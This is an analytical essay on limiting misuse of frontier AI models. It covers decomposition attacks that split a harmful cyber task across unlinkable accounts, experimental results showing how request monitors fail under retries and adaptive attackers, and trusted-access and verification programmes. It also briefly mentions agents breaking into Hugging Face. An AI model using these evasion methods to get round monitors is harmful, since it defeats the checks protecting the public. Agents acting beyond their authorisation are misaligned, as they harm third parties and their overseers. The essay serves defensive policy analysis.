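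Monitoring might work when almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask for C. D in the formula is then small, and the provider can block C while refusing few legitimate users. This may be true of some specialised steps in biology, but much less often of ordinary programming functions.

### The experiment with 91 tasks

To test the theory, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks that they could run safely in a closed environment. They kept a task only if commercial models refused it outright and an open model with its refusals removed could not complete it alone. The protected service also had to answer each piece separately, and the pieces had to work when combined. The main experiment used 91 tasks, split into 365 pieces in total.

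The researchers then generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces in different settings and wordings. Software tested the answers to confirm that each supplied the working function the attacker had requested. The researchers also included a large collection of unrelated requests. They limited wrongful blocking to 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

Preventing all of these tasks requires blocking at least 1,998 of the 11,393 matched requests (D = 1,998), or 17.5%. A monitor at the 1% limit can block about 114. The formula gives a minimum attack success rate of 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%, even if the monitor can identify exactly what every request supplies.

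The table shows how some of the tested monitors did on held-out tasks when the attacker had one attempt.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Groups similar requests across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Judges each request with a summary of earlier ones | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifies single requests by their wording | 94.6% | 1.3% |
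| Matches requests to known pieces and keeps a record | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Knows exactly what each request supplies and combines all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |

No monitor that stayed within both limits stopped more than a few attacks. On 11 further families of tasks that the monitors' developers had not used, at least 99% of attacks on monitors within the limits succeeded after one attempt, and all succeeded after two. The monitor that judged a summary lowered the success rate to 2.5% on those tasks, but only by blocking 64.7% of the matched requests.

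The test may have been unfair to the practical monitors. All the matched requests began with the same text, and four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters, so they often stopped before reaching the question. The version that groups requests was also the researchers' own adaptation, so its result is weak evidence against the original design. When the researchers removed the shared text, the monitors could no longer distinguish the attacker's requests from the harmless ones, as the theory predicts. The theorem does not depend on any of these monitors.

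The 1% limit on wrongful blocking is also a choice. Anthropic accepted far more wrongful blocking when it blocked almost all of biology at the launch of Fable 5. A provider that sends blocked requests to a weaker model might accept blocking 17.5% of a narrow group of requests to prevent a serious harm. But it would need to know in advance which tasks and pieces to guard, and the experiment cannot show how often real users ask for such pieces.

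### Recognisable users and repeated attempts

A provider can do much better if legitimate users are recognisable. Suppose a technician's account has asked about B every week for a year. The service can answer that account and block the first request for B from any new account. This stops an attacker who uses new accounts and has only one attempt, with almost no loss to the technician.

In the best case that Sun and colleagues tested, the harmless requests for each piece came from a stable group of this kind. The monitor prevented every attack while blocking about 0.8% of matched requests, compared with 17.5% when every harmless user also used a new account. Most arrangements fell between these extremes. With harmless requests assigned to accounts at random, the median attack success rate at the 1% limit was about 80%.

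This advantage largely disappears when people can try again. If the chance that a request gets through is r for each of n pieces, and the attacker has R independent attempts at each, the chance of collecting all the pieces is:

(1 − (1 − r)^R)^n

If a task is split into three pieces and each request has a 30% chance of getting through, an attacker who needs all three succeeds 2.7% of the time with one attempt per piece and about 92% of the time with ten. The attacker also learns from each refusal which requests get blocked. The monitor gets no comparable feedback, because nothing shows whether a blocked request came from an attacker or a technician.

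In the experiment, a single retry defeated the monitors that had worked best. One had stopped every attack in its favourable setting, but nearly 99% succeeded after one retry. In a separate test, an automated attacker that learned only from what the service allowed and blocked had a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never adapted.

Part of the theoretical effect comes from how the researchers count mistakes. A technician whose request is wrongly blocked will also try again, and ten wrongful blocks of the same person count as ten mistakes toward the monitor's 1% limit. At that limit, the attack success rate in the best case therefore rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. If the provider instead counts each person once, and only when all their attempts fail, the formula gives the same attack success rate for any number of attempts. This may be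 closer to what users care about, although ten refusals are more annoying than one. This way of counting helps only if the monitor blocks every rewording of the same piece, which the practical monitors failed to do.

### Identity checks and the price of an account

The theorem applies only when the service cannot link the attacker's accounts. Reliable identity checks would let the service link them, unless the attacker can pass as several people. The service could then count all of a person's requests together, as the account-level monitor does, and a refusal would still apply when the person tried again. But identity checks require people to give the provider personal information, which could discourage some legitimate users. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-protecting credentials as an alternative. Such a credential could let someone prove that they have only one account without revealing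 their name.

A provider can also charge for new accounts. An attacker who needs three pieces and makes up to ten attempts at each, using a new account every time, needs at most 30 accounts. At $1 each, that is $30, which would deter hardly anyone. At $100 each, it is $3,000, which might stop an amateur but not a well-funded group. A legitimate user normally pays only once, and so pays far less than the attacker, but a $100 fee would still exclude students and others who cannot afford it.

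Waiting periods and limits on new accounts work in a similar way. They delay the attacker at every attempt, while an established user may never notice them. A provider could restrict only the guarded subjects, so that a new user can ask about cooking or tax immediately but has to wait for detailed help with virology. None of these measures can reveal that two verified people have agreed to share their answers.

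### Keeping conversations for 30 days

A monitor cannot compare today's request with one that the provider has deleted. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began to require that all prompts and replies be kept for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' platforms. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no data, and customers could not opt out. Little changed for consumer subscribers, whose plans already included a retention period. Anthropic said it would not use the data to train new Claude models.

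In the A, B, C example, the rule would let a monitor connect a question about A with a question about C asked three weeks later. If the user waited five weeks, the monitor could connect them only if the provider had kept a warning or summary from the earlier conversation. Keeping records longer would not help if the questions came from accounts the provider could not link.

The loss of privacy affects everyone who uses the model, including the vast majority who never ask about a guarded subject. A company's prompts may contain patient records, legal advice or details of unreleased products, which an intruder could steal or a court could demand while the provider holds them. Retention can also deter people with no interest in anything dangerous. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, refused to run its private test questions on Fable because the provider would retain them.

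Anthropic later softened the rule. Its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that models such as Fable 5.1 still require 30-day retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception. For organisations whose legal or privacy duties make this difficult, Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. Automated monitoring continues under this programme, but customers can keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications.

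The headline in the trade publication CX Today, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, since the exception is temporary and covers only some customers. The publication also advises buyers to ask what "zero retention" includes, because a provider might delete prompts but keep logs, technical data or safety warnings.

Providers could also store less. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested needs at most 30 requests per user, and OpenAI's safety summaries replace whole conversations with short notes. Both methods reduce the amount of text a breach could expose, but they keep the material most likely to embarrass or incriminate someone, and the notes can be wrong. If customers hold the data, a breach of the provider would expose less, but a task divided between two companies' accounts may be harder to detect, because a monitor would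 need both companies' records to find that each had requested a different part of the task.

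## Who should be allowed past the limits, and on what proof?

A technician who asks about A, B and C in one week can look exactly like an attacker, even to a monitor with complete records. To tell them apart, a provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport or confirmation from an employer. With this evidence, the provider can offer trusted access, meaning looser limits for users whose identity or profession it has checked.

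### What a provider can't learn from a conversation

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type this to fix the code, or an intruder might type it to attack it. If asked for a reason, the intruder can give the same one as the programmer.

Deciding whom to allow past the limits is even harder in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support a weapons programme. Anthropic writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm." According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims. Claude helped with much of the research,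 so the headline describes only part of what happened.

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | The classifier blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit write-ups of the work |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The classifiers guarded the stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
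| A collection of venom molecules, meant for painkillers and other drugs | The work went ahead largely unhindered |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | The work went ahead largely unhindered |

The chikungunya application proposed studying how the virus spreads and evades immunity, work that could help vaccine developers or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. It linked the application to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

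The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem. Someone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever their research is for. In the last case, the researcher also told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That is more suspicious, though scientists can have ordinary reasons for confidentiality. When Anthropic banned the accounts in the two cases about venoms and toxins, it cited its regional rules, which it could enforce without establishing anyone's purpose.

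Even someone who honestly states the purpose of their work might be wrong about it. Anthropic cites the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. The cases support the first conclusion better than the second, because at least some of these scientists worked at credible institutions and might have passed a check on their profession. To keep them out, a provider would also have to judge their institutions and governments.

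### Two ways to decide without trusting the user's story

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes separating two decisions that refusal training combines. As the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns the content to a risk category. Other software then checks whether the user has the verification that category requires. If not, the service stops the answer and explains which verification would unlock it.

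The first version would have only two categories. General programming and everyday questions would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. Outside companies that already check identities would do the verification. If the classifier were unsure about an answer, the service would still give it to the user but log it for later review. The service would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

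Wybitul expects this to stop unverified users from carrying out decomposition attacks. Whether it does depends on how the provider defines the categories. If A, B and C all count as everyday questions, an attacker can ask all three without credentials, but if C is restricted, everyone with an ordinary reason to ask about it needs an institution to vouch for them.

The classifier could be separate from the model, like the ones Anthropic uses. Wybitul also suggests using gradient routing to confine knowledge of a field such as virology to a small module inside the model. A learned switch would turn the module on whenever a response required that knowledge, and the same signal would trigger the credential check. A user could not easily hide a question from the check without also hiding it from the module needed to answer it. This design is theoretical, and Wybitul notes that it still needs testing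 in large models.

*Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes two prompts that asked for identical actions, including extracting login credentials and deleting the logs that record who did what. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other because the stated intent differed. Irregular argues that a provider assessing a cyber request should ignore stated intent and rate the technical content on five scales from low to high. Its experts rated the example as follows.

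| What the experts assess | Their rating of the example |
|---|---|
| How much of an attack the reply would carry out | Meaningful, because it would perform core steps |
| How much harm could follow if the user is an attacker | Moderate |
| How much technical expertise the reply shows | Low to moderate |
| How much the reply would improve the user's defences | Limited |
| How often legitimate users ask for this | Rarely |

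A provider can turn the ratings into a rule. Irregular's strictest example allows a request only if the possible harm is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate, so the service would refuse both prompts. Irregular warns that this rule would probably also block many useful defensive requests.

The ratings make refusals more consistent and easier to audit, but they still depend on expert judgement, and a provider would have to automate them. Irregular also rates each prompt separately, so its method could miss a decomposition attack.

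Under a rule based only on content, a provider would give the same answer to a thief and a penetration tester, someone a company hires to break into its systems and find weaknesses. Wybitul's proposal lets the provider treat them differently when the tester can prove an affiliation and the thief can't. A provider could combine the two approaches by using content ratings to decide how much proof a request needs. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar by requiring more proof for riskier kinds of work.

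### OpenAI's trusted access programmes

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users faced fewer obstacles, but OpenAI still prohibited them from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without authorisation. It later added more tiers and offered the highest one GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on vulnerability research. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams but initially limited the new model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

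By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a publicly documented flaw in a web-programming tool. When a user asks for a working demonstration of the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 builds the demonstration and a test server to run it on. It declines a further request to try the attack on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead.

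The last request is legitimate only if the website's owner has agreed to it, and checking the user's identity can't show that. OpenAI therefore paired GPT-5.5-Cyber with stronger verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse, and at first offered it only to defenders of critical infrastructure. These measures can deter users from lying about permission and help OpenAI trace those who do, but they don't prove that the owner consented.

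In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate cyber safeguards around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is meant for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can help develop and test attacks in authorised research. To get access to Daybreak, applicants must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal statements about how they will use the models.

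The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports OpenAI's measurements of how often the models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

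Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse them. Nearly all the change came from training a different model to comply. The figures don't measure how often the models wrongly refuse legitimate requests, or how much Blue helps with everyday defence, since the test covered only advanced work.

A model that refuses fewer requests isn't necessarily better at the whole job. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than plain Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to the new model's shorter, less detailed reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the new model outperformed OpenAI's other models at every task. The Next Web's account is more convincing because it names the tests where the model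 did worse and gives OpenAI's explanation for one of them.

Refusals can also hurt defenders during an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the people responding to the intrusion could not use frontier models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue solves this problem. A company that applies only after an attack begins would still have to wait for verification, so defenders need to apply in advance.

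Since September 1, every individual Daybreak account has required a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. OpenAI has also developed newer security models since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the Mythos model with one of them, GPT-6 Cyber. The August completion rates may therefore not describe the models Daybreak members use now.

OpenAI handles biology separately. It asks applicants to verify their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and their research purpose must fit the organisation's mission. Its life science research programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but some restrictions remain.

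### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic has exempted some users from its weapons classifiers since at least 2025. Its Cyber Verification Program originally offered one level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this with three tiers that all include its most capable Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

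| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations that do offensive testing | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, building exploits and other attack tools | Testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
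| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work, account security | Also proof of expertise, background checks, company-controlled devices | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and an in-depth review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. In-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. As with OpenAI's programme, this confirmation is a promise by the applicant. Anthropic also wants evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or certification directory, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

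In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and damage in the physical world. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, which does not stop attackers who hide theirs. Anthropic warns approved users that some of their requests may still be wrongly refused, but it does not say how often.

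The programme is still changing. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. Red Team reviews now take longer than their two-week target because of high demand. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications from companies that wanted to build security products on these models in October, but it now accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. From December 15, Defense Access will require logins that resist phishing, which is tricking someone into giving up a password.

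Approval for cybersecurity does not loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards. Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In early August, Anthropic had only promised a route for researchers. Vetted life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable, while Fable has kept its limits. In the A, B, C example, a technician at an approved laboratory might get help with C from Mythos, while Fable sends everyone else's question to a weaker model.

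### Independent researchers and poorer countries

Verification favours people whose work is officially documented. To be considered for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with security certificates, and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. A skilled tester who works alone cannot apply for that tier. Universities and companies in poorer countries may also find it harder to pay for certificates, subscriptions and managed computers.

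Applicants who have all the required documents can still be refused because of their location. In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might turn down an organisation, including the organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert its access or a government could force it to share that access. A researcher can do little about either risk. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

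Providers can reduce the unfairness without dropping the checks. Both companies admit individuals to their defensive programmes, and Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days. A provider could also accept references from established researchers or a local university. Wybitul lists unequal access among the proposal's drawbacks and hopes that better verification will reduce it. But easier paperwork won't help people whom a provider excludes because of their government, who are left with weaker models or another company's service.

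### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An attacker who can use someone else's account may not need to pass a check. In September, Anthropic described criminals who stole a customer's API key, a password that lets software use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's cyber programme requires organisations to replace such keys at least every seven days, and will not permit the keys in any tier after December 15. A seven-day limit would have reduced the thieves' access from three weeks to at most one, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

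Hardware keys and phishing-resistant logins protect against stolen credentials, but not against a customer who shares access willingly. The smallpox-family grant application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. To reduce this risk, Anthropic allows verified users to work only for their own organisation unless they get separate approval. A firm that uses Claude to provide security services may give its customers only finished work that its staff have reviewed, so the customers never prompt the model themselves.

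The hardest person to stop is someone with a real job and passport who decides to misuse the access they helped secure. A background check might reveal a criminal record, but it can't predict that decision. For Red Team and Specialized Access, Anthropic admits only people on the team named in the application and limits the number of users, so it has fewer people to watch. It also keeps records of their conversations by default so it can investigate suspicious activity. These measures should work better against repeated misuse than against one harmful answer the user has already received.

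A state weapons programme poses a different problem because the institution itself may be dishonest. Scientists at a laboratory like those in Biopreparat could pass every personal check and truthfully describe the research as defensive. A provider would need intelligence about the laboratory, which is one reason to have governments help review access to the most dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards may cause harm through misalignment, where the model acts against its user's wishes, as well as through misuse. Even an honest, approved tester therefore needs limits on tools, such as a closed test network. Goller likewise argues that companies have to enforce these limits in their own systems because the model's refusals cannot.

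### Privacy and the power to refuse

Security researchers sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example when they investigate a government or a powerful company. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's cyber programme with the identity checks that banks run on customers. Researchers have to give their real names before they start work, so the provider holds both proof of who they are and a record of what they are investigating.

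An outside company could check the documents and tell the provider only that the person qualifies. That would reduce the damage from a leak, but the provider would still see the prompts.

Providers also learn things that scientists have not published. In September, Anthropic pointed out that researchers accidentally reveal secrets to the model, and that AI companies can see activity that governments cannot. It presents this as good for public safety because it can warn the authorities. The same access could let a company or its government study a foreign laboratory's plans. A scientist who applies for trusted access should assume that the provider might do more with suspicious conversations than block them.

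Private companies also decide who gets past the limits. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A laboratory that has built a project around the model could lose access partway through. Applicants can reapply with better evidence, but this is not an appeal to an independent body.

In the companies' defence, they are deciding only who may use their models for certain work, and scientists are still free to do the research without them. This defence is reasonable while other tools work nearly as well. It weakens if a few companies' models are far ahead of everything else, because losing access could then make a laboratory uncompetitive.

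ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that experts have called on governments to regulate AI instead of relying on the industry to police itself. Public rules could give applicants clear standards and a right to appeal. But governments can cut off legitimate users. After the US restricted Fable 5 in June, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the restrictions took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. A government might also favour its own country's companies and laboratories, so appeals would need to go to someone independent of both the provider and the government.

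### Thousands of verified users or a short list of partners?

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, about 40 organisations were getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for wide release. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, objected to "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity and argued that every team needs to be able to secure its systems.

A short list has an obvious advantage, since each extra user is another person who might misuse the model or lose control of an account. Suppose that one verified user in 10,000 does so. With N users, the chance of at least one such case is:

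1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

If one in 10,000 approved users would misuse their access, the chance of having at least one such user is about 10% among 1,000 users, such as 40 organisations with 25 users each, and about 86% among 20,000. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the real rate might be lower on a short list because the provider can examine each partner more carefully.

The benefits of a short list can reach people who aren't on it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and Google's fix protects Chrome users who aren't part of Daybreak. But a few large partners are unlikely to examine the private software of every hospital or small business. Their own staff have to do it, or hire a firm that has access. OpenAI lets security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their products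 and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Far more organisations can benefit this way without having unrestricted access.

The case for broad access also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In February, OpenAI expected many providers to offer models with strong cyber skills soon, including models that anyone can download. If so, withholding a model from defenders leaves them at a disadvantage. But if the restricted model is far ahead of what attackers have, each month of limited access gives the first partners time to fix the worst flaws.

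Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes have become more alike. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its scheme for selected partners, to about 150 more organisations, and now lets individuals with a paid plan apply to use Mythos for defensive work. OpenAI has a broad programme but reserves its most permissive models for a narrower group within it. Tiers like these let a provider approve thousands of people for mostly defensive work and limit other work to a short list of users.

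The case for a short list of approved users is stronger in dangerous biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can quickly make a population immune to a new pathogen. Few people need help with the most hazardous experiments, which usually require specialised laboratories that a provider can inspect or ask a regulator about. A provider can limit help with those experiments to the people on the list without requiring proof of identity for ordinary biology, such as a student's questions about how vaccines work.
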